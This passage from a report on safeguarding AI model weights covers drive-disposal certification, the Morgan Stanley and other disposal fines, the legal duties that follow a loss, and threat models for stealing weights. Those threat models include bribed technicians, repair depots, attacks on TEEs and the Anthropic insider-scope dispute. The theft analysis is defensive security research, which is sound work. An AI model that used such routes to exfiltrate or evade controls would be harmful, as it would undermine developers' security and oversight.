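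| Who can remove a firm? | i-SIGMA's board | The certification body | The Basel Action Network, among others |

Auditors for the NAID AAA certification check locks, alarms, background checks and serial-number logs. If a vendor erases solid-state drives, the auditor also brings two test drives for it to wipe and randomly picks two it has already wiped. A laboratory then tries to recover data from all four, and the vendor isn't certified if any of them is readable. But the vendor knows which drives the auditor brought, and two random picks are a small sample. If a tenth of the vendor's "erased" drives were still readable, both random picks would pass 81% of the time.

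The auditor also watches four two-minute clips from the past 90 days of video. This can show that the cameras work, but it would almost never catch a theft.

The fines are small. A first violation of a rule in the most serious category, which includes access control and the handover of drives to subcontractors, carries a $1,000 fine, the price of two used drives in the example above. A second violation of the same rule within the next two audits leads to a new audit, and a third goes to a council that may recommend expulsion to the board of directors, which makes the final decision. The council can also act on reports of egregious violations, so a firm that was selling customers' drives might face expulsion before a third violation. However, a vendor under temporary suspension can keep operating as a certified member, though i-SIGMA's website shows the suspension.

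R2 separates writing the rules from certifying facilities. In *Getting Certified*, SERI explains that it writes the auditing rules but makes no decisions about individual facilities. Each facility picks a certification body, which sets its own prices and may grant or revoke the certificate. A defense of the program in *Resource Recycling* (2021) argues that this keeps R2 free from conflicts of interest. That is true of SERI, but the certification body still wants to keep its client, who can move to a competitor. SERI checks a sample of the audit reports to catch poor work.

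R2 requires a yearly internal audit of data security by someone competent and independent. According to BitRaser, a facility that destroys drives must also show that its process is 100% effective, though the technical reference is still the 2014 edition of NIST's guide. If a facility passes drives to a vendor that lacks R2 certification for erasure, an independent auditor must check that vendor every year. SERI also carries out its own unannounced inspections, which last one to four hours, and reports any concerns to the certification body. SERI's *Understanding R2v3 Remote Surveillance Audits* describes how an auditor can tour a facility through a worker's phone, which saves money but leaves the worker in control of the camera.

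Since 2018 e-Stewards has also required every certified facility to hold NAID AAA (Basel Action Network's *e-Stewards Electronics Recycling Certification Adopts NAID AAA Data Security Certification* (2018)). Its own most useful addition is GPS tracking, which the group announced in Resource Recycling (2016). It said it would hide trackers in discarded equipment and follow them through certified firms. Auditors see what a firm does on the day they visit, so tracking adds evidence of where an item went when the firm thought nobody was watching.

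### Do certified firms do better?

A certified firm has at least let somebody check its claims. This is the main argument for certification schemes, and a good reason to avoid a vendor that has never been audited. Morgan Stanley, for instance, gave old equipment to a moving company with no experience of destroying data. Certified vendors must also carry insurance, screen their employees and keep logs, which a customer would otherwise have to negotiate.

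Nobody appears to have published evidence that certified firms lose fewer drives than uncertified ones. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, studied the R2 and e-Stewards certifications in 2016 by interviewing people and observing certification audits. Such a study can show whether auditors work consistently, but it can't compare certified firms with uncertified ones. A comparison would also have to account for careful firms probably being more likely to seek certification.

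Certified firms have cheated. Total Reclaim, the largest electronics recycler in the Northwest, was an e-Stewards member while it secretly shipped old flat-screen monitors to Hong Kong, where workers were exposed to mercury. The Basel Action Network exposed the exports with trackers and then withdrew the company's certification. The Department of Justice's *Owners of Northwest's Largest Electronics Recycling Firm Sentenced to Prison* quotes the judge as saying that the conduct lasted seven years. Both owners were sentenced to 28 months in prison, and Staub (2019), in *Total Reclaim owners sentenced to federal prison*, puts the restitution at more than $945,000. Monitors hold no data, but customers didn't get the service they had paid for, and years of scheduled audits hadn't stopped the exports.

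Later results were better. Recycling Today reports that 18 e-Stewards firms passed unannounced inspections and tracking in 2021 and 2022. But a count of passes doesn't give a failure rate, and a firm that handles a tracked monitor properly may still employ someone who steals drives. SERI acknowledges in its license terms that "every audit affords only a sampling" and that no amount of compliance can guarantee a result.

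Certification is therefore a sensible minimum for a vendor that collects scrap, but weak protection for readable drives that have held model weights. A developer that has to send intact drives away could adapt the tracker idea by adding decoys, which are working drives that contain only harmless files and a fake password that raises an alarm if anyone tries it. If a thief took 1% of the drives at random, the chance of at least one decoy being stolen in a year would be about 40% with 50 decoys a year and 95% with 300. The alarm would go off only if somebody read the drive and tried the password, so the developer should also search auction sites for the decoys' serial numbers.

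## What have regulators punished?

Regulators have fined several organizations for losing control of readable drives, and in each case the drives held personal information. In the best-documented case, the American bank Morgan Stanley hired a moving company to dispose of its old servers and later paid $101.5 million in penalties. Most of the rules behind these fines would not cover a drive that held only model weights.

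### Morgan Stanley and the moving company

In 2016 Morgan Stanley closed two data centers that served its wealth-management customers, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022), the moving company that handled the equipment had bid for the job together with an e-waste firm. The e-waste firm was supposed to wipe the devices and resell them, and Morgan Stanley would receive 60% to 70% of the proceeds. But the bank formally approved only the moving company, which its risk assessment described as a business in trucking, storage and long-distance moves.

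The plan worked for a short time. The e-waste firm logged each device in a database that Morgan Stanley could check at any time but never did. Then the moving company dropped the e-waste firm and began selling unwiped devices to another company, which Morgan Stanley had never vetted. The database entries and certificates of destruction stopped, and either change should have prompted Morgan Stanley to ask why.

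The new buyer could have erased the drives, but it thought they were already blank. It issued "certificates of indemnification", in which it stated only that it had taken possession of the equipment and assumed the risk of loss. The moving company forwarded these to Morgan Stanley and called them certificates of destruction. They carried the buyer's letterhead, so anyone who opened one would have seen an unfamiliar company and no mention of wiping. Morgan Stanley didn't review them, and it kept paying the moving company for erasure that nobody had done.

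About 4,900 devices left the two sites this way, including 53 disk arrays with about 1,000 hard drives. Many of the devices couldn't store data. Because the arrays split files across their drives, as NVIDIA's servers do, Morgan Stanley's policy advised against moving several drives from one array together without secure transport. The movers left the drives in their shelves, and the buyer resold the shelves with the drives inside.

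In October 2017, nearly a year after the project ended, an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed Morgan Stanley that he had bought some of its drives in an online auction and could read the data. The bank bought them back. In 2021 it obtained 14 more from another buyer, and 13 of those together held at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. The SEC found that most of the drives were still missing in September 2022. About 8,000 backup tapes had also gone to the unvetted buyer, and the only evidence that anyone destroyed them was an email the buyer sent 18 months later.

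Records can be hard to reconcile even when a vendor does destroy the drives. In a smaller job in early 2017, the moving company disposed of 61 servers from Weehawken, New Jersey, and supplied a certificate that didn't identify their 244 drives. The serial numbers on the corrected certificate didn't match Morgan Stanley's, because the drives had more than one serial number and the bank and the movers had recorded different ones. The drives no longer existed by then, so the bank had to reconcile the records using information from the manufacturers. An operator can avoid this by specifying which serial number everyone scans.

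Morgan Stanley learned of problems with the moving company's records in March 2017. In May it lowered the company's risk rating from "moderate" to "low".

### The branch servers

Morgan Stanley also lost track of servers from its local offices. These stored fragments of recently opened documents so that staff didn't have to fetch them from a data center again, just as AI servers cache weights to avoid fetching them again. The servers could encrypt their data, but the bank left the feature off until 2018. Even then, a flaw in the manufacturer's software limited encryption to newly written data, so destroying the key would have left some of the older files readable.

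The bank retired about 500 of these servers in 2019 and found in February 2020 that four were missing. A broader inventory in 2021, which included servers retired earlier, found another 38 missing. S&P Global, citing a report based on court papers, says the bank later recovered some of the servers that went missing in 2019. The SEC's order lists 42 servers as missing and mentions no recovery.

### Three penalties for the same failures

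The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, acted first. Its *Consent Order* (2020) found that two Morgan Stanley banks had chosen their vendor carelessly, monitored it poorly and kept an inadequate inventory of the customer data on the devices. The SEC's case followed in 2022. Debevoise's *Lessons From the SEC’s Most Recent Reg S-P Action* (2022) identifies it as the first enforcement of the Disposal Rule, which requires firms to take reasonable measures to protect consumer-report information when they dispose of it. Six states then reached a settlement, announced in the Vermont Department of Financial Regulation's *Attorney General Clark and Commissioner Gaffney Announce $595,000 Settlement with Morgan Stanley* (2023).

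| Date | Who acted | Penalty | Duty in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2020 | OCC | $60 million | Security guidelines for banks |
| September 20, 2022 | SEC | $35 million | Safeguards Rule and Disposal Rule |
| November 16, 2023 | Six states | $6.5 million | State laws on consumer protection, personal information and breach notices |

The states' terms are the most useful to other companies because they set out what Morgan Stanley had to do afterward. Under the Florida Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2023), the firm must destroy equipment that holds data on site where possible and bar its disposal vendors from reselling or donating hardware that contains customers' information. It must also assess every disposal vendor each year, require vendors to hold their subcontractors to its security requirements, and keep an inventory with serial numbers where possible.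 The states concluded that proper vendor controls and inventories could have prevented both incidents.

None of the regulators had to show that a customer had lost money. Morgan Stanley told InvestmentNews, in *Morgan Stanley hit with $35 million SEC fine over data security*, that it hadn't detected any unauthorized access to clients' information or misuse of it. The consultant in Oklahoma had evidently been able to read some of it, but he reported the problem instead of exploiting it. With most of the drives missing, the bank had little chance of detecting misuse. It settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings, and separately paid $60 million to settle a customer class action.

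Morgan Stanley notified roughly 15 million customers in July 2020, almost three years after the consultant's email. The OCC notes that it directed the bank to send the notices about the data centers.

### A hospital, a photocopier and a bankruptcy

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Brighton and Sussex University Hospitals £325,000 for breaching the Data Protection Act, which required it to keep personal data secure. The ICO's *NHS Trust fined £325,000 following data breach affecting thousands of patients* (2012) reports that drives sold in online auctions in 2010 held records, some relating to HIV, of tens of thousands of patients and staff. The Independent's *Big fine for NHS trust over data leak* explains that the hospitals had asked their IT provider to destroy the data on 1,000 drives. The provider gave the job to an individual subcontractor, who took at least 252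 of the drives, most of which were put up for sale online.

Rossi's *NHS Trust receives largest ever data breach fine* quotes the hospitals' chief executive as saying that they had recovered every drive the subcontractor put on eBay and that no sensitive data had become public. He also said they couldn't afford the fine and would appeal. Digital Health's *Brighton pays data breach fine* (2012) reports that they ended up paying £260,000, which matches the 20% discount for prompt payment.

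In the United States, the insurer Affinity Health Plan returned leased photocopiers without erasing their hard drives, which it had also failed to account for in its security planning. CBS News bought one of the copiers and found prescriptions, blood-test results and a cancer diagnosis, according to the Hunton Privacy Blog's *HHS Settles with Affinity Health Plan over Photocopier Security Breach* (2013). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said up to 344,579 people were affected. Affinity paid $1,215,780 to settle potential violations of federal health-privacy rules. The settlement didn't depend on proof that anyone had misused the records.

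In a more recent Dutch case, someone acquired IT equipment from the estate of a bankrupt healthcare company, found a hard drive with personal data on clients and staff, and tipped off the regulator. Taylor Wessing's *Hefty fine for Dutch bankruptcy trustee for breaching privacy rules* (2025) reports that the regulator fined the bankruptcy trustee €310,000 for breaching the duty to protect personal data with technical or organizational measures under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The known harm was that an outsider found the data. When the trustee appealed, the court ruled that the trustee counted as a "data processor". A trustee selling a failed AI startup's servers would be in a similar position if the drives held users' data.

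### Why the owner usually pays

In the Morgan Stanley and Brighton cases, a contractor sold the drives, but regulators fined the organization that had collected the data. Hiring someone else to erase a drive doesn't transfer the legal duty to protect what is on it. The contractor can still be sued, and its employee can be prosecuted, as happened in the Kanagawa theft. But a lawsuit may recover little if the contract limits damages to the vendor's fee or if a small subcontractor has no money to pay.

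This is hard on a customer deceived by its vendor, as Morgan Stanley was by the moving company, but the customer chooses the vendor and is usually the only party that knows how sensitive the data are. Regulators have also punished failings that the customer could have corrected, mostly in how it chose a vendor, counted its own equipment and checked the work. A lack of expertise does not excuse the customer either. Baker McKenzie's *HMI Institute of Health Science in breach of its protection obligation* describes a 2024 decision to this effect in Singapore, which fined a training institute S$10,000 for poor oversight of a vendor. That vendor was decommissioning a website, but the same reasoning would apply to a server.

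Liability can extend beyond the owner, as the Dutch trustee's case shows. So if a drive with users' data goes missing from servers that a developer rents, both the developer and the cloud company would probably have duties under European privacy law.

### If the drive held only weights

The rules behind these fines protect information about people, and recent US changes have strengthened them without extending them to model weights. Lowenstein's *SEC Brings Cybersecurity and Identity Theft Controls Case Against Registered Investment Adviser* explains that the amended Regulation S-P, which contains the two SEC rules Morgan Stanley broke, requires closer oversight of service providers. The final compliance deadline was June 3, 2026. Foley & Lardner's *Amended Regulation S-P* adds that firms must report breaches of customer information within 30 days. The regulation covers investment firms and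 their customers' data, so an AI developer that lost a drive of weights would have no duty under it.

An AI developer's server drives may contain personal data, though. They can hold logs and users' requests as well as model weights, and models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Losing a copy of such a model could therefore be a personal-data breach in Europe, which companies normally have 72 hours to report.

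If the weights really contain no personal data, the developer's duties depend on where it operates and what it has promised.

| Law | Duty to protect weights? | Duty to report a lost drive? |
|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret law | No, but careless owners may lose their rights | No |
| Contract | Only if the contract includes one | Only if the contract includes one |
| US securities rules | No | For listed companies, if the loss is material and counts as a cybersecurity incident |
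| US export controls | No specific storage rule in force | No general duty |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must follow their own published practices | Only if the theft results in death or injury |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with "systemic risk" | For serious incidents |

Trade-secret law lets a developer sue someone who steals its weights, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. The weights qualify as a trade secret only if the developer took reasonable measures to keep them secret. A developer that let a moving company sell its unwiped drives might fail that test. Suing is also of limited use against a thief in a country that won't enforce the judgment, or a buyer who never realized what was on the drive.

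Contracts can fill some gaps. A business that pays for a customized model can require the developer to report any loss of the model's weights, and the developer can require the same of its cloud company and disposal firm. Without such a clause, a vendor that noticed a drive was missing might have little reason to report it.

Under a 2023 SEC rule, companies listed in the United States must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Losing one drive with an eighth of an old model might not be material, but losing a complete copy of a company's best model probably would be. The rule covers unauthorized events on or through a company's information systems, which plausibly includes the theft of a drive from a running server, but less clearly includes a disposal firm's resale of a drive months after its removal. Private companies have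 no such duty, though they still can't mislead their investors.

Export controls add little risk of punishment for failing to guard a drive now that the US government has abandoned its rule on storing weights. Knowingly sending a model to an embargoed country could still be illegal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Unauthorized access to model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If all eight data drives from a server with a full copy of a model disappeared, that provision would not require the developer to report it until somebody got hurt, and investigators might never trace the injury to the theft. A similar New York law, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline and is due to take effect in January 2027. The federal government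 has opposed state AI laws, so these duties may not last.

The EU has the strongest rules. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the extraction of model weights, though the Act itself doesn't specifically define weight theft as a serious incident. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, about three times what Morgan Stanley paid in penalties.

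Most reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident or decides how serious it is, so a company that doesn't inventory its drives may never have to report anything. Regulators treated Morgan Stanley's poor inventory as a violation in itself, so its ignorance didn't protect it. European regulators could treat a developer that loses track of its weights the same way. But California lets developers write their own security practices, which could say little about disposal.

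## How likely is it that an AI developer loses weights this way?

There appears to be no public case of anyone stealing an AI developer's weights through a data-center technician, a repair depot or a discarded part. In the SAP, Kanagawa and Customs cases, people apparently took hardware to sell it. By 2024, RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. Neither involved hardware. Meta had been giving its LLaMA model to approved researchers when a copy appeared online, and the French company Mistral blamed the other leak on an employee of an early customer.

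This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place and the developer may never notice. RAND says most state-backed hacking groups operate for years before being discovered. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Suppose each theft of weights had a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be 59% if there had been five thefts, but only 12% if there had been 20. The lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence against a wave of thefts but only weak evidence against a few.

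Physical losses of data other than model weights are common. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches, almost 12% of which had some physical element. That figure probably includes many lost laptops, so it doesn't show how often anyone steals from a server.

### RAND's estimates

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* scores each route from 1 to 5 by the chance that a single operation succeeds. The table converts the scores for the seven physical routes into percentages and adds two routes that involve suppliers and staff.

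| Route | Amateurs and opportunistic professionals | Crime syndicates and insiders | Leading state-backed groups | Most capable states, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access | Up to 20% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Planted portable devices | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Devices in other locations | Up to 20% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Evading locks and cameras | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
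| Defeating tamper-resistant hardware | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Military takeover | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% |
| Vendors with access to information | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Bribes | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |

For direct physical access, insiders and crime syndicates score the same as leading state-backed groups, which may mean that authorized access to a site helps an attacker about as much as a government's resources do.

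RAND counts an attack as a success if it directly helps the attacker toward the weights, even if several obstacles remain, so these percentages are not the chance of losing the weights. RAND also assumes the victim is an average technology company with only basic security (SL1), and scores the most capable attacker in each class. A developer with guards, escorts and locked drives should face a lower risk.

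The scores are also expert judgments from 2024, not measured success rates. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND describes each score as a rough center of their opinions, which varied widely for physical attacks. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to the techniques behind AI models. Its experts rated threats that work through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. Those ratings may not apply to weights, because an employee can give away a technique in conversation but not a terabyte of data.

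### One theft, step by step

Suppose an intelligence service wants the 1 TB model from the earlier examples, which is held at a well-run site. The service could bribe a technician to take the eight data drives from one server. It could also attack a running server that protects the model with a TEE, but it would then need a corrupt administrator as well as a technician.

The percentages below are invented for illustration. Each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

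| Step | Locked data drives | Running server with a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit someone with access | 40% | 20% |
| Reach the right machine | 50% | 80% |
| Take the data in usable form | 80% | 5% |
| Defeat the encryption | 5% | 50% |
| Gather enough shards | 50% | 90% |
| Leave unnoticed | 50% | 50% |
| **All six steps** | **0.2%** | **0.2%** |

Encryption is the most important safeguard for the drives. If they were unencrypted, the thief's overall chance of success would rise twentyfold, to 4%. Making any other step certain would multiply it by at most 2.5. Encryption matters even more for discarded drives, since a buyer at an auction doesn't have to recruit anyone or get past a guard, though one drive may hold only an eighth of the model.

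The hardest step in stealing weights from a running server is capturing a usable key with laboratory instruments in a guarded hall. The thief then has to use that key to obtain the model's decryption key, which would unlock every shard at once. At a repair depot, with no escort and plenty of time, the chance of capturing the first key might be 50% instead of 5%, and the overall chance of success would be about 2%.

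Multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent underestimates the risk of theft, because a site that leaves its drives unlocked is probably also bad at keeping count of them. If one site in ten left its drives unlocked and had a 90% chance of missing the theft, an attempt there would succeed about 7% of the time. The average across all ten sites would be 0.9%, and the careless site would account for four fifths of it. The attacker may also try repeatedly. Fifty independent attempts, each with a 0.2% chance of success, would give nearly a 10% chance of at least one success, although a failed attempt would probably alert somebody.

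### The dispute over Anthropic's commitments

In these examples the thief has to deceive the company that runs the data center. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, considered what would happen if that company were the thief. He posted it on LessWrong, the forum he runs. Under the ASL-3 security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic then promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams.

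Habryka pointed out that Claude runs in many ordinary Amazon and Google data centers, and that Anthropic had just added Microsoft as a provider. An executive at one of these companies could order staff to alter the access logs, or to route a new Claude server to a machine the company chose. The company's espionage team would then have almost unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights, and Habryka thought a competent team could extract them without much difficulty. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy, though he didn't consider the choice especially reckless.

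Anthropic's staff disagreed about what the policy covered. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, replied that ASL-3 protections applied to every cloud environment. Holden Karnofsky said the scenario was out of scope because a May 2025 update had excluded "sophisticated insiders". The policy defined these as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Karnofsky counted cloud companies' staff among them and cited CISA's definition of an insider, which doesn't depend on who employs the person.

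Habryka objected that the policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers, and that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read "insider" so broadly. He estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 potential attackers from the policy's protection, instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners were authorized to access the weights. But the policy refers to access to the systems, which a technician can have without being authorized to see the weights, so Habryka's reading was more accurate on this point. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the wording.

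Another commenter argued that access to a server room doesn't give someone access to the data. Amazon's Nitro system, for example, gives no employee, however senior, a way to reach customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that claim. This is a good answer to the worry about administrators, but it is less convincing against an attack by a team with instruments and unlimited time. Habryka replied that such attacks have a long history, and that Anthropic's own work on confidential inference implied that current data centers weren't ready for them.

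He meant Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to running models inside TEEs so that the developer need not trust the cloud company. It partly supports him. The most convenient place to keep the model's decryption key is the cloud company's own key service, but the guide warns that the company then "essentially has access to it", both physically and over the network, and could decrypt the weights. A developer can avoid this in two ways:

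- It can run the key service on its own machine, which is hard to build securely and has to communicate with the cloud over an outside network.
- It can run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this.

The guide describes designs, not what Anthropic uses, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic's providers could take the weights. Those designs also protect less against physical attacks than Habryka suggested. The guide lists cold-boot attacks among the flaws a developer inherits from the hardware. For such flaws, it mainly advises watching for new disclosures and installing patches promptly, but patches can't stop the interposer attacks that researchers published later that year.

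Karnofsky also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve a theft. Others in the discussion added that the executives would risk prison and their companies could lose far more than they could gain. Habryka agreed that the scenario was unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%. He compared such a theft to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which was also irrational in hindsight.

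The invented numbers in the table can show how much an executive's support would matter. If recruiting, reaching the machine, gathering the shards and getting away each had a 90% chance of success, and laboratory conditions raised the 5% to 50%, the attack on a running server would succeed about 16% of the time. Multiplying that by Habryka's 6% gives roughly a 1% chance of theft in a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 6%, which is one person's guess.

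Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the 2026 version its most significant update yet. The old policy set required security measures for each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put them in place. Anthropic has dropped some of those commitments. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains that the company must now publish a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security among other topics. He thinks the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. The argument over the word "insider" is therefore about a superseded text, but a cloud company's staff can still reach the machines.

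### Easier ways to steal a model

Most thieves would probably try another method before going through a technician or vendor. RAND gave crime syndicates a 60–80% chance of finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw, compared with 40–60% for direct physical access. It gave leading state-backed groups more than 80%. A flaw in a popular browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state can use it against many targets without sending anyone near the data center.

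In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the lead researcher on RAND's study describes how hackers linked to Russian intelligence broke into the software company SolarWinds and used its updates to plant hidden access in 18,000 organizations. They then chose more than 200 of these for further attacks. By contrast, a bribed technician gives the attacker access to only one site. The main advantage of physical theft is that it avoids network monitoring.

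A researcher with permission to read the full weights is a better target for a bribe than a technician. Nevo doubts that the head of any leading AI company has 50 employees who they could each be 98% sure wouldn't steal the weights. Even with 50 such people, there is about a 64% chance that at least one would steal them, if they decide independently. Technicians are often paid less and may be easier to recruit, but in the table, a recruited technician has only a 0.5% chance of delivering the model from locked drives. If a recruited researcher had a 50% chance, the researcher would be the better target even if they were a tenth as likely to accept the bribe.

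Theft through hardware access could become more likely as developers improve their other defenses. If nobody can read the full weights directly and the network limits how fast data can leave, bribing a researcher or hacking in remotely becomes less useful. Clinton (2026) predicted in a conference talk that software would stop shipping with security bugs within two to five years, because AI models would check all of it. He argued that this advantage depends on keeping those models' weights secret, and that confidential computing protects them. If he is right about software, thieves will have more reason to attack hardware, where current TEEs are weakest.

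### What developers publish

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish some of their security practices. In its report on its ASL-3 standards, Anthropic says they are meant to prevent misuse and protect weights from theft. An appendix to Anthropic's broader risk report gives an overview of model weight security and lists some notable controls.

Developers have reasons to keep some details private. Clinton told Habryka that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships, and Habryka accepted that publishing more could help attackers. But a developer could safely disclose whether its policy treats a cloud company's technicians as insiders and whether drives that have held weights ever leave a site intact. It could also report how many of these drives it failed to account for in the past year, since that number alone would be of little use to a thief.
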